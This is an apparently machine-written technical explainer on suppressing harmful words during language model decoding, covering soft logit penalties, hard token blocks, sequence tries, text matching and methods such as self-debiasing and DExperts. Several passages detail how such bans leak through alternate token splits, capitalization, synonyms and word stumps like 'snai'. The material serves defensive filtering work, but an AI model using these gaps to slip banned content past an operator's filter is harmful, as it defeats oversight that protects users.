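# Soft logit penalties and hard token blocking: suppressing harmful text while a language model writes

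## How a model picks its next token and where an operator can intervene

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time. A token is the unit the model reads and writes, and can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The operator of a model (the company or researcher who runs it or builds a product on it) often wants to keep some text out of the replies, such as slurs, a private person's name or instructions for making a poison. Operators can retrain the model, or check each finished reply and throw away the bad ones. They can also change how likely each next token is while the model is writing, which needs no retraining and acts before anyone has seen the text. Most operators care about what the tokens mean, but the most common form of this method works on the tokens themselves.

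### From text to probabilities

The next token depends on the prefix, which is the prompt and everything written so far. OpenAI's help page on this kind of control uses the prefix "To make soup, you'll need a" as an example.

First a tokenizer, a fixed conversion program, cuts the prefix into tokens and replaces each with an ID. A space before a word usually counts as part of the token, so the same word can have more than one ID. In an older version of the page, written for GPT-3.5, OpenAI gave the ID of "time" as 2435 without a space in front of it and 640 with one.

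The model then turns each ID into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, which mix in information from the rest of the prefix. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. From the activations at the last position, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Real vocabularies have tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, but suppose for simplicity that the only possible continuations are "pot", "saucepan", "ladle" and "blender", with logits of 4, 3, 2 and 1.

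A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

probability of token i = e^(logit of i) ÷ (sum of e^(logit) over all tokens)

For "pot" that is 54.6 ÷ 84.8, or 64.4%. "Saucepan" gets 23.7%, "ladle" 8.7% and "blender" 3.2%. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 10 to all four would leave the probabilities unchanged. Because the probabilities must sum to 100%, any probability "pot" loses goes to the other words.

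### Picking one token

The simplest rule is greedy choice, which always takes the most likely token, here "pot". The alternative is sampling, which draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities. Either way, the software appends the chosen token to the prefix, and the model starts again with the longer text.

Temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the gaps between logits and raises the probability of "pot" to 86.5%. A temperature of 2 halves the gaps, which lowers "pot" to 45.5% and raises "blender" to 10.2%. In vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, a temperature of zero means greedy choice.

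Most systems can also cut off the unlikely tokens before the draw and rescale the rest. There are several ways to place the cut:

- Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens. With k = 2, only "pot" and "saucepan" survive.
- Top-p, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p. With p = 0.9 it keeps "ladle" as well, since "pot" and "saucepan" together reach only 88.1%.
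- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a given fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.2 the bar is 12.9%, and "ladle" drops out again.

All of these methods set some tokens' probabilities to zero, but they select those tokens by rank or probability alone, so they won't remove a slur that fits the prefix well.

### Four interventions

To suppress particular content, an operator has to specify a target. In two of the four methods, the target is a list of tokens or strings, which this report calls the listed tokens.

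- A soft penalty subtracts a finite amount λ from a listed token's logit, which multiplies its odds by e^(−λ) and leaves it possible.
- A hard block sets a listed token's probability to zero.
- A sequence constraint applies a rule to the text as a whole, such as "this phrase never occurs", and restricts each step so that the finished text obeys it.
- Activation steering adds a vector to the model's activations, or limits them, before any logits exist, and so shifts the scores of many tokens together.

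The first two are easy to work through on the soup example, with "pot" as the only listed token:

| Word | Unchanged | Soft penalty, λ = 2 | Hard block |
|---|---|---|---|
| pot | 64.4% | 19.7% | 0% |
| saucepan | 23.7% | 53.4% | 66.5% |
| ladle | 8.7% | 19.7% | 24.5% |
| blender | 3.2% | 7.2% | 9.0% |

"Saucepan" gains the most in both cases because it was already the second most likely word, and softmax preserves the ratios among the untouched words. If "pot" were a harmful word and "saucepan" a synonym for it, the block would have removed "pot" but left about two thirds of the probability on a word with the same harmful meaning. Unlisted equivalents are synonyms, spellings and paraphrases that carry the same harm as a listed word but are not on the list. The four logits are invented, so the table shows only that this can happen.

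Blocking a word can also let back in words that a truncation rule would have removed. With min-p at 0.2, "ladle" was originally too unlikely to keep. Once "pot" is blocked, "saucepan" becomes the most likely word, the threshold is 13.3%, and "ladle" is well above it. This assumes that the software blocks before it truncates, so an operator who uses both should check the order.

### What each method needs

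A soft penalty or a hard block requires access only to the logits. A provider can let customers adjust these through a parameter in its API (application programming interface), which a customer's software uses to send requests to a model on the provider's machines. Activation steering requires access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, because the operator has to intervene in the layers while they are computing. An ordinary customer therefore can't use it on models available only through an API.

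Sequence constraints fall in between. Some are available as API parameters. A customer can supply a JSON schema, a formal description of a data format, and OpenAI promises in *Create chat completion*, the reference for its Chat Completions API, that the output will match it. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, also documents grammars for the GPT-5 series. Its example grammar requires a question of up to 200 characters ending in a question mark, then a new line, then an answer ending in an exclamation mark. This restricts the form of the text but hardly limits its content. The grammar also applies only to what the model passes to a software tool. In Microsoft's sample output, the message to the user ends in a full stop, which the grammar would have forbidden. An operator who wants another kind of constraint, such as a ban on a phrase anywhere in free prose, will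 usually have to run the model on their own machines.

### The logit_bias parameter

Most people first encounter these methods through OpenAI's logit_bias. The customer sends a list of token IDs, each with a number from −100 to 100, and OpenAI's software adds that number to the token's logit before sampling. OpenAI describes values between −1 and 1 as a nudge, −100 as a ban, and 100 as an exclusive selection. Strictly speaking, −100 is still a soft penalty, because it multiplies the token's odds by about 4 × 10^(−44) instead of setting them to zero, though the difference is too small to notice in practice.

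In the older help page, OpenAI banned both forms of "time" and asked GPT-3.5 to continue "Once upon a". The model continued with "midnight dreary", as in the opening of Poe's *The Raven*. OpenAI also tested a positive bias to bring the word "microwave" into recipes. With a bias of 1, which multiplies the odds by about 3, the word often failed to appear. With a bias of 10, which multiplies them by about 22,000, it appeared too often. OpenAI settled on 5, which multiplies them by about 150.

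OpenAI is more careful on the current page about what a ban achieves. It warns that even at −100, the word can still appear with different capitalization or as a series of smaller tokens, and that a bias on a fragment of one word can affect other words that contain the fragment.

The same API also offers a blunter tool, the stop sequence. The customer names up to four strings, and the model stops writing as soon as it produces one of them. The returned text omits that string, so the reader never sees it, but the reply also ends there.

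### Who can still use it in late 2026

Developers probably can't use logit_bias on OpenAI's newest models. These are reasoning models, which write hidden working before they answer, and in May 2026 Microsoft listed logit_bias among the parameters that reasoning models do not support, as it had in 2025. The 2026 list appears alongside models up to GPT-5.5, so applying it to later models is an inference, but OpenAI's own documents support it. *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless they have switched reasoning off. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject requests to switch it off. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning, so they look like the current models most likely to accept logit_bias. The GPT-6 guide doesn't mention the parameter, however, so a developer should send a test request before relying on it.

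Operators can't rely on older models for long. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which answer without hidden reasoning, along with their mini versions, on January 14, 2027. OpenAI recommends its Responses API for new projects, but that API's reference, *Create a model response*, doesn't list the logit_bias parameter. Google's Gemini API also lacked it in 2025. In a developer forum thread titled *We need a logit_bias parameter*, someone replying on Google's side promised to pass the idea to the product team as a feature request.

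People who run open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, have much more control. vLLM has its own logit_bias setting, as well as settings that restrict output to a list of allowed tokens or to a specified structure. It also has a "bad words" list that can block words made of several tokens. If "saucepan" is banned and the tokenizer splits it into "sauce" and "pan", vLLM allows "sauce" and blocks "pan" only directly after it. The model can still write "frying pan", which a plain bias against "pan" would prevent.

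By 2025, Hugging Face Transformers, a standard Python library for running models, had equivalent options called sequence_bias and bad_words_ids, and the server in llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, accepted a logit_bias field. Option names change between releases, so the installed version's manual is the reliable source. An operator who has the weights can also edit the logits directly with a few lines of code. Token-level suppression is therefore now mainly a technique for open-weight models, and customers of the strongest closed models have mostly lost access to it.

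### Measuring how much has changed

KL divergence measures how far a changed distribution lies from the original. With q for the changed probabilities and p for the original ones, it is

KL(q‖p) = sum over tokens of q × ln(q ÷ p)

The natural logarithm gives the result in units called nats, and zero means the two distributions are identical. In the soup example, the divergence is 0.42 nats for the soft penalty and 1.03 for the hard block. For a hard block, the divergence is just −ln of the probability left over, here −ln(0.356). It therefore grows with the probability of the blocked token, from almost zero for a token the model hardly ever uses to a large value for its most likely one.

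The order of the two distributions matters. KL(p‖q) for the same block is infinite, because "pot" has a nonzero probability in the original distribution and zero probability in the changed one. KL divergence also doesn't measure meaning, so KL(q‖p) would be 1.03 whether "saucepan" was a harmless alternative or another way to express the same harm.

Computing KL divergence exactly requires the full distribution at every step. vLLM can return the log-probability of every token in the vocabulary, while OpenAI's API returns log-probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens.

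Perplexity applies to a finished text. It measures how unlikely the text is under a language model:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln(probability of each token, given its prefix))

If a model gives the two tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as though the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. When perplexity rises after an intervention, the text is often less fluent. But perplexity can also rise because the model used its second choice of word, such as "saucepan" in a recipe, and the text still reads well.

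### What counts as success

Operators use "suppressing" text to mean quite different things. Sometimes they mean that a string must never appear. For example, a hospital may need to keep a patient's name out of every summary. A single occurrence is then a failure, and a plain text search will find it.

More often the operator wants a particular meaning to appear rarely. Instructions for making a poison are dangerous in any wording, so searching the text for listed words proves little. A person or a trained classifier has to judge what the text conveys, and those judgments give only an estimate of how often the meaning appears.

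The third aim is to make a style less frequent. A company may want its assistant to swear less but not mind a swear word inside a quotation. A single reply can't show whether this aim has been met, and an assistant that can no longer quote a rude line from a novel has been restricted too much.

The same completion can pass one of these tests and fail another. OpenAI's older help page gives the example of a cook who owns no pot, bans the word "pot", and is pleased when the recipe suggests a saucepan instead. For a cook with no cookware at all, that recipe would be as useless as one that called for a pot.

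## Turning a harm into something a decoder can match

A person recognises a slur or a recipe for poison by its meaning, but the decoder, the part of the software that picks each token, needs a test it can compute at every step. An operator can base this test on a token ID, a fixed sequence of tokens, a pattern in the written text, or a score for meaning. Each option can catch more harmful text than the one before it, and each produces its own kind of false alarm.

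### Single tokens

A token ID is the simplest target. The decoder changes one logit at every step, without tracking earlier text. This is enough for a word that is always encoded as the same single token, but few words are. A leading space changes the ID, as in the "time" example on OpenAI's help page, and a capital letter can too.

An early GPT-3 example shows how a word can get past a single entry. It comes from *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, which Latitude, the maker of the text adventure game AI Dungeon, wrote about six months into the model's beta. Latitude asked GPT-3 for the capital of France, using greedy decoding. The most likely token was " Paris", with its leading space, at a natural log probability of −0.88, or 41%. The second was " par" at −2.04, or 13%. GPT-3 had no token for lowercase " paris" and could write it only as " par" followed by "is".

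With a bias of −1, the log probability of " Paris" fell to −1.61 (20%) and that of " par" rose to −1.72 (18%), so the model still answered " Paris". With a bias of −10, it answered " paris" in lowercase. Latitude then penalised " par" as well, and the model wrote "France is a country", because the penalties had suppressed the correct answer along with its spellings. GPT-3 is long out of date, but tokenizers still give different IDs to different forms of a word.

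Latitude also let players ban words from their stories. Some players banned "suddenly", which they associated with their character getting killed. Latitude ran a case-insensitive search of the vocabulary for the word and found three tokens: " suddenly", " Suddenly" and "Suddenly". The lowercase form with no leading space had no token of its own. OpenAI accepted at most 300 biased tokens per request at the time, so a hundred words like this one would have reached the limit.

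A token ID also can't separate two senses of a word. An operator who bans " pot" to keep drugs out of the replies also blocks the word when it means cookware. Punctuation is hard to ban because a quotation mark or bracket often shares a token with the characters next to it, so removing it can take hundreds of entries in the ban list.

### First-token collisions

Many names, chemical terms and rare words are split into several tokens, so an operator who can penalise only single tokens has to choose one of them. Latitude chose the first, and admitted that this could keep out acceptable but rare words. Common words are mostly unaffected, because they tend to have their own tokens.

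*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025), a paper on removing overused phrases from model output, gives the example of "catatonic". If the tokenizer splits it into "cat" and "atonic", banning the first token removes every word that starts with that token, including "cat" itself. Banning the second token does less damage here, since few other words contain "atonic". But always banning the second token would be a bad rule, because the second token of " paris" was "is".

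Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, measured how many tokens a ban on word beginnings can block. They had two models play an Italian version of Taboo, a party game in which a player describes a word without using certain other words. One of their methods reduced each forbidden word to its stem, then banned every token that began with the stem or was itself the beginning of the stem. On one card the forbidden list included the phrase "per la miseria", roughly "what a misery". The software treated "per" ("for") and "la" ("the") as forbidden stems and banned 2,171 tokens, among them " permitting" and "larghezza" ("width"). Over 194 cards, the method banned an average of 469 tokens per card, out of a vocabulary of 262,145.

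That is under 0.2% of the vocabulary, but vocabulary share is the wrong measure of the ban's effect because most tokens are rare. A ban on the Italian words for "for" and "the" affects nearly every sentence.

### Token sequences and tries

A sequence test, like the "bad words" list in vLLM, waits for the last token of a match. Software can store the list as a trie, a tree in which sequences with the same beginning share a branch. Suppose an operator bans three words and the tokenizer splits them as follows:

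- "saucepan" into "sauce" and "pan"
- "sauceboat" into "sauce" and "boat"
- "panhandle" into "pan" and "handle"

The root of the tree has two branches, "sauce" and "pan". The "sauce" branch leads to "pan" and "boat", and the "pan" branch leads to "handle".

At the start, no listed word is one token from completion, so the decoder changes nothing. If the model writes "sauce", the decoder moves down that branch and penalises or blocks "pan" and "boat". If the model continues with "for the fish" instead, the decoder drops the partial match and returns to the root. The decoder also checks the root at every step, because a new match can begin at any token. After "frying pan", for example, it blocks "handle" because "pan" has started a new match.

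vLLM gets the same result from a few lines of code without a tree. At every step it goes through the whole list and compares the latest tokens with all but the last token of each entry. Where they agree, it sets the logit of the last token to minus infinity. A trie saves work when the list is long and many entries start alike.

This code compares only tokens the model has generated, so if a user's prompt ends with "sauce", the model can begin its reply with "pan".

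vLLM also leaves some forms of a banned word off the list. It encodes each word without a leading space and then with one, but it keeps the second version only if both have the same number of tokens. In GPT-3's vocabulary, "suddenly" needs at least two tokens without the space, while " suddenly" is one, so vLLM would drop " suddenly", the form the word normally takes in the middle of a sentence. Typing the space into the banned word doesn't help, because the code strips it off. An operator would have to ban that token separately through logit_bias. vLLM doesn't add capitalised forms either.

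### The price of waiting for the last token

A sequence test acts only after the model has written the start of the word. Suppose, with invented figures, that at some point in a medical note the model gives "cat" a probability of 30%, and once it has written "cat" it gives "atonic" 98%. Blocking "cat" produces a KL divergence of 0.36 nats. Blocking "atonic" instead produces none in the 70% of cases where the model writes another word and 3.9 nats in the other 30%, for an average of 1.2 nats across all cases. In that 30%, the decoder has to pick from the 2% of probability that remains, and the text already contains an unwanted "cat".

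Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding-Level Taboo*, tested how models cope when tokens are blocked in the middle of a word. They gave models 100 school mathematics problems and removed the two most likely tokens, either whenever the model was about to start a new word or whenever it was about to continue one. Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight model from Google, solved 81% of the problems when tokens were removed at word starts, but only 1% when they were removed inside words. All four model families scored between 1% and 5% in the second condition. Removing tokens every time a model tries to continue a word is much harsher than banning a few words, so the scores don't predict how much an ordinary blocklist would reduce accuracy. They do suggest that a block does more damage inside a word than at its start.

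The delay still makes sense when the first token is common and the banned word is rare, as with "cat" in a pet shop's chatbot. If the model often starts to write the banned word, an operator may prefer to block the first token, or to let the decoder go back and choose again after a full match.

### One string, many tokenisations

Both token tests assume that the model will split a word the way the tokenizer does, but models don't always do this. The tokenizer turns a text into one standard sequence of tokens, while the model picks its tokens one by one, and nothing forces it to pick the standard ones. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from GPT-2's tokenizer. The tokens "t" and "he" produce the word "the", which normally has a token of its own. The string "Hello, world" has hundreds of encodings, and an ordinary model gives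 each of them some probability, usually a small one.

The number of ways to split a text into tokens grows exponentially with its length, as *Broken Tokens?* (2025) points out. "Catatonic" has nine letters, so there are eight places to split it. That allows up to 2⁸ = 256 versions, although the real number is lower because many fragments aren't in the vocabulary. A list of token sequences would need an entry for each valid split.

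This also happens in ordinary use. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, sent models the same prompt 100 times and compared replies with identical text. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct translated a sentence about a Brazilian river into German, two identical replies used 26 and 28 tokens because the model had split "südöstlichen" and "Brasilien" differently. For Turkish and Swahili, at least 7% of prompts led one of OpenAI's GPT-5 models to produce the same text with different token counts. In longer translations, once a GPT-4o model had split a word in a non-standard way, it usually split that word the same way afterwards. So if a token list misses a name once, it will probably miss it again in the same reply.

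Some evidence suggests that the problem is small. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) compares two tries that restrict a model to a list of permitted strings. One holds characters and accepts any tokenisation of a string, while the other holds tokens and accepts only the standard tokenisation. With greedy decoding on Qwen3-8B, the two produced identical token sequences in all 100 samples at each of four list sizes, from 500 to 5,000 strings.

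That result offers little reassurance to someone building a ban. With a list of permitted strings, the model can still use the standard split into tokens, and it does. A ban blocks only that split, so the model can write the same string with other tokens. After "sauce", with "pan" blocked, it can still write "p" and then "an", and the reader sees "saucepan". A token trie is therefore the stricter choice for enforcing a list of permitted strings, but it lets more through when used for a ban.

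### Matching the written text

Text matching closes this gap because it ignores token boundaries. Before each choice, the decoder checks how the text would read with each candidate token added, and blocks any candidate that would complete a forbidden string. If "pan" is forbidden, it blocks "an" after "p" just as it blocks the single token "pan". The decoder needs to keep only the most recent characters, one fewer than the length of the longest forbidden string. vLLM applies the same rule to stop sequences. It searches the decoded text and holds back one character fewer than the length of the longest stop sequence, so that the reader never sees the beginning of a match.

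The table compares three tests for "catatonic". Apart from the first row, the splits are invented.

| What the model writes | Block "cat" | Block "atonic" after "cat" | Match text, ignoring case |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat + atonic | caught | caught | caught |
| c + at + atonic | missed | missed | caught |
| Cat + atonic | missed | missed | caught |
| cat + nip | wrongly caught | allowed | allowed |
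| in a stupor | missed | missed | missed |

Kim and Choi (2026) used this kind of text match in *A balloon effect*. They told Qwen3-4B that it loved snails, asked it to continue lists of numbers, and banned all digits. The model wrote "Snail" repeatedly. They then blocked any token that would complete "snail" in the lower-cased text, even when the word was spread over several tokens. The model switched to "snai". When they also banned "sna", it produced "snill", "snoo" and "snip". The matcher worked as designed, but a reader can still tell what "snai" means. Like a token trie, text matching blocks only the token that would complete the banned word, so the start of the word stays in the output.

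A plain search can also match too much, finding "rape" inside "grape" and "therapeutic". Matching only whole words avoids that, but then "rapes" and "rapist" need their own entries. Regular expressions, which describe families of strings, can cover such endings and even sentence patterns. Paech and colleagues use one to match "It's not X, it's Y".

A whole-word test has to wait until the word is finished, since "rape" might still turn into "rapeseed". The second method that Candussio and colleagues tried therefore bans nothing in advance. It compares the stem of each completed word with the forbidden stems and backtracks if they match. "Per" and "la" stayed available on the card where the other method had banned 2,171 tokens. With Gemma 3 4B, neither method let a forbidden word through. With gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the whole-word check let one through verbatim in 1%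 of descriptions when the model reasoned first.

A ban can also miss characters that look alike, because computers encode a Cyrillic "а" and a Latin "a" as different characters. When Kim and Choi banned digits, they included circled, superscript, full-width and Chinese numerals. They also removed tokens that contain only part of a character, which can't be read as text until the next token arrives. With precautions like these, at most 0.064% of list items broke a ban on a whole set of characters.

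### Scores for meaning

No string test catches "in a stupor". To catch it, the operator needs a score for what the text conveys, which can come from a trained classifier, similarity to known examples, or the model's own activations. Such a score can catch equivalent phrases the operator never listed. It can also flag a news report about a poisoning, or a refusal to explain how to poison someone, because both share a subject with actual poisoning instructions. It works poorly on half a sentence, because the meaning may depend on the other half.

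A score for a concept also doesn't reliably catch exact words. In a third condition, Candussio and colleagues found the feature in Gemma 3 4B that responded most strongly to each forbidden word and pushed the model's activations away from it. The forbidden words still appeared verbatim in 31.4% of descriptions, compared with 52.1% when no words were forbidden. A hospital that must keep a patient's name out of its summaries therefore needs a text match, even if it also uses other methods.

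### Building and checking a list

An operator who has settled on strings can build the list in this order:

1. Write down the forbidden strings with their plurals, other endings and common misspellings. Make a second list of harmless text that must stay possible, such as "grape" if "rape" is forbidden.
2. Run every string through the tokenizer of the exact model in use, with and without a leading space, in lower case, with an initial capital and in full capitals. OpenAI recommends its tiktoken library for this. The function in its example reports an error if a string isn't a single token.
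3. Search the whole vocabulary for tokens that contain a forbidden string, and read the results before banning anything. A function word like "per" is easy to spot at this stage.
4. Choose the narrowest test that fits the aim. Token IDs will do for making a word rarer if all its usual forms are single tokens. Use token sequences if the word has several pieces and an occasional miss is tolerable, and text matching if the string must never appear.
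5. Feed each forbidden string to the decoder token by token and confirm that it blocks the last step. Repeat this with odd splits, including one letter at a time. A token list will fail here, and the operator then knows how large the gap is.
6. Feed in the harmless list the same way and confirm that all of it gets through.
7. Generate replies to realistic prompts and search the decoded text for the forbidden strings and for stumps like "snai". To find non-standard splits, decode each reply and encode it again, a check that Vieira and colleagues call the round-trip test. If the tokens come back different, the model used a split that the list may not cover.
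8. Start again from step 2 whenever the model changes, because the same ID can stand for a different token in the new one.

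## Setting the strength, from a small penalty to a complete block

Once the list exists, the operator has to decide how strongly to suppress the words on it. A soft penalty has one setting, λ, and a hard block is the limit as λ goes to infinity. The same λ can barely affect one word and nearly remove another, and the sampling settings can turn a mild penalty into a ban or cancel it.

### The penalty formula

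If a listed token starts with probability p, a soft penalty of λ changes it to

p × e^(−λ) ÷ Z

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. If the listed tokens had total probability P before the penalty, then Z = (1 − P) + P × e^(−λ). An unlisted token's probability goes from p to p ÷ Z.

The table gives e^(−λ) for four penalties, and the resulting probability of a single listed token from three starting points.

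| λ | e^(−λ) | Starts at 1% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.37% | 26.9% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.14% | 11.9% | 93.1% |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.007% | 0.67% | 40.0% |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.00005% | 0.005% | 0.45% |

After a penalty of 5, a token that had a 99% probability still appears two times in five. Probabilities this high are common in the middle of a word, where a sequence penalty acts.

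Small probabilities also add up over a long text. If a listed token has a 1% chance at each of 500 steps, it has a 99.3% chance of appearing at least once. With λ = 5 that chance falls to about 3%, and with λ = 10 to about 0.02%. Because it never reaches zero, a string that must never appear still needs a block.

As λ grows without bound, e^(−λ) approaches zero and Z approaches 1 − P. The probability of each listed token then approaches zero, and that of each unlisted token approaches p ÷ (1 − P), the same probabilities a hard block gives. The formula fails only if the listed tokens hold all the probability. In that case, a finite penalty has no effect because it lowers every available logit equally, and a hard block leaves no token to pick.

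### Why a block is the smallest change that works

A decoder can give "pot" zero probability in many ways, such as by moving its whole share to "blender". Of these, the hard block stays closest to the original model, as measured by KL divergence. To see why, let p be the original distribution, S the total probability of the unlisted tokens, and r the hard block's distribution, which is p ÷ S on unlisted tokens and zero on listed ones. Let q be any distribution that gives the listed tokens zero probability.

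1. For every unlisted token, p = S × r. Therefore q × ln(q ÷ p) = q × ln(q ÷ r) − q × ln S.
2. Add this up over all tokens. Since q sums to 1, KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖r) − ln S.
3. The term −ln S is the same for every q, so only KL(q‖r) can make a difference.
4. KL divergence is never negative. This follows from the fact that ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. The negative of KL(q‖r) is the sum of q × ln(r ÷ q), which is at most the sum of r − q over the tokens that q uses, and that is at most zero.
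5. KL(q‖r) is zero only when q = r. The hard block is therefore the closest distribution, at a distance of −ln S.

In the soup example, giving all of "pot"'s share to "blender" would cost 2.06 nats, twice as much as the block.

A soft penalty has the same property when the operator wants the listed tokens to keep some chosen total probability c, above zero but below P. For any distribution with that total, the divergence splits into these parts:

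KL(q‖p) = c × ln(c ÷ P) + (1 − c) × ln((1 − c) ÷ (1 − P)) + c × (divergence among the listed tokens) + (1 − c) × (divergence among the unlisted tokens)

The choice of c fixes the first line of costs, the two logarithms. The other two terms reach zero when each group keeps its internal ratios, and a uniform soft penalty does exactly that. The penalty that hits the target is

λ = ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) − ln(c ÷ (1 − c))

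Lowering the probability of "pot" from 64.4% to 5% requires λ = 3.54, and the KL divergence of the new distribution from the original is 0.80 nats. This λ is right for only one prefix. After another prefix, "pot" starts at a different probability, so the same λ lowers it to a value other than 5%.

*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) uses a more general version of this result, which covers whole texts and several requirements at once. For example, every text must be about sports, and half of the texts must mention a female character. An absolute requirement, such as the one about sports, gives the original distribution restricted to the texts that obey it and rescaled. A requirement about rates, such as the one about female characters, gives an exponential factor like e^(−λ), usually with a finite λ. When an operator mixes the two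 kinds, some of the λs may tend to infinity. Knowing the best distribution over texts doesn't provide a way to sample from it one token at a time, so Khalifa and colleagues trained a new model to approximate it.

Two papers describe the difference between a penalty and a block geometrically. *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes a decoding rule as a preference among distributions together with a set of permitted distributions. In *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026), a hard constraint shrinks the permitted set before optimisation starts. A soft penalty leaves the set as it is and changes only which distribution in it scores best.

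"Closest" still takes no account of meaning, so a synonym for the blocked word gains along with the rest.

### How greedy decoding and truncation change the effect

With greedy decoding, a soft penalty has no effect until it exceeds the token's lead over the next-best token, and then it blocks the token completely. The logit of "pot" is 1 higher than that of "saucepan", so the model still writes "pot" every time with λ = 0.9 and never writes it with λ = 1.1. A bias of −1 wasn't enough in Latitude's GPT-3 test because " Paris" led " par" by 1.16.

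The gap between a word's logit and that of its strongest alternative varies from step to step. Under greedy decoding, a fixed penalty λ therefore blocks the word when its lead is smaller than λ and does not change the output when its lead is larger. This is a problem for harmful words, because the penalty fails where the model is most likely to produce them.

Low temperatures come close to this behaviour. Dividing by a temperature of 0.1 after subtracting λ multiplies both the penalty and the gap by ten. Raising λ from 0.8 to 1.2 then lowers the probability of "pot" from 88% to 12%, compared with a drop from 45% to 35% at a temperature of 1.

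Truncation can also turn a soft penalty into a complete block if the sampler applies the penalty before truncating, because the penalised token can fall below the cutoff. With top-k at 2, a λ of 2.5 blocks "pot" by dropping it to third place. With min-p at 0.2, any λ above about 2.6 also blocks it. An operator who chose a soft penalty so that the assistant could still quote a swear word may have banned the word without noticing.

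When truncation comes first, with top-p at 0.6, only "pot" remains, because it alone has 64.4% of the probability. A soft penalty then has no effect, and a hard block leaves the decoder with no token to choose.

### Fixed penalties and penalties that depend on the prefix

OpenAI's logit_bias adds the same number to a token's logit at every step. This works for a slur, which is offensive almost anywhere, but not for a word like "her". *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) gives the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", where "her" is likely to begin a description of an assault. The word is harmless in most other sentences, and an assistant that always avoided it would be much less useful.

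Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, worked out when one fixed list of biases is good enough. They start with a reward for the finished text and a penalty, measured in KL divergence, for moving away from the original model. The best correction to a token's logit then depends on how the text is likely to turn out if the model writes that token now and continues as it normally would.

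In a simple case, harmful texts have a reward of −λ, harmless texts have a reward of zero, and each nat of KL divergence subtracts one unit of reward. If a token leads to harm with probability h, its ideal penalty is −ln(1 − h + h × e^(−λ)). In an invented example, "her" leads to harm 60% of the time after "he grabbed" and 0.1% of the time after "he thanked". With λ = 5, the ideal penalties are 0.91 and 0.001, so no fixed penalty on "her" is right in both contexts.

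A fixed bias is exactly optimal only if the differences between tokens' ideal corrections are the same at every prefix. Otherwise, Cohen and colleagues' guarantee weakens in proportion to the mismatch and to the square root of the text's length. They tested the method on mathematics, science questions and answer length, but not on harm. A learned fixed bias raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 30.3% to 33.1%. It shortened the model's answers from 941 tokens to 864, whereas fine-tuning, which can respond to context, cut them to 466.

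### Two early methods: self-debiasing and DExperts

A prefix-dependent penalty needs information about which tokens are risky at each step. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, got it from the model itself. At each step they ran the model twice, once on the plain text and once with an introduction saying that the text contains, for instance, a threat. The introduction makes threatening words more likely. Where a word's probability rose by d, they multiplied its original probability by e^(−kd), with k a constant that sets the strength. If a word rose from 10% to 30% and k was 10, the logit penalty was 2.

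They also considered a hard version that would set the probability of every such word to zero, but rejected it because perplexity becomes infinite if a test text contains even one token with zero probability. The soft version's probabilities sometimes rounded down to zero too, so they never let the factor fall below 0.01. This caps the logit penalty at 4.6, which would reduce a token's probability from 99% to about 50% if nothing else were penalised.

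Schick and colleagues compared their method with a hard block on 403 words, using GPT2-XL and 1,225 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts that tend to provoke toxic continuations. They evaluated the continuations with Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier. The average in the table covers six kinds of toxic text.

| Method | Average | Threats | Profanity | Perplexity on ordinary text |
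|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 39.4% | 16.2% | 53.5% | 17.5 |
| Self-debiasing, k = 10 | 28.8% | 11.3% | 39.1% | 17.6 |
| Self-debiasing, k = 100 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 24.6% | 21.4 |
| Word block | 27.2% | 15.4% | 34.8% | not given |
| Word block and k = 10 | 22.2% | 11.7% | 29.0% | not given |

On average, the word block did about as well as mild self-debiasing. It reduced profanity by a third but barely reduced threats, which people can make in ordinary words. Self-debiasing with k = 10 also failed at times. Given one prompt about a man swearing at a mother, the model produced the same repeated death threats, word for word, with and without the penalty. The decoder used beam search, which is related to greedy decoding but follows the few most likely continuations, so the penalty may have been too small to close the gap in score between the threats and the alternatives.

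For 100 prompts with k = 100, human raters found toxicity in 19.7% of continuations, down from 39.0%. They rated the penalised text slightly more fluent, even though perplexity had gone up.

DExperts uses two extra models to adjust the main model's logits. Liu and colleagues trained an "expert" on comments that no human annotator had marked as toxic and an "anti-expert" on toxic ones. At each step they added α × (expert's logit − anti-expert's logit) to the main model's logit, with α = 2. If the anti-expert gives a word four times the expert's probability, the word's odds fall by a factor of 16 relative to a word on which the two models agree, which is a logit penalty of 2.77. Words that are more probable under the expert than under the anti-expert get a boost. DExperts removes tokens that are too unlikely under the main model before making the adjustment, so the boost can't bring them back.

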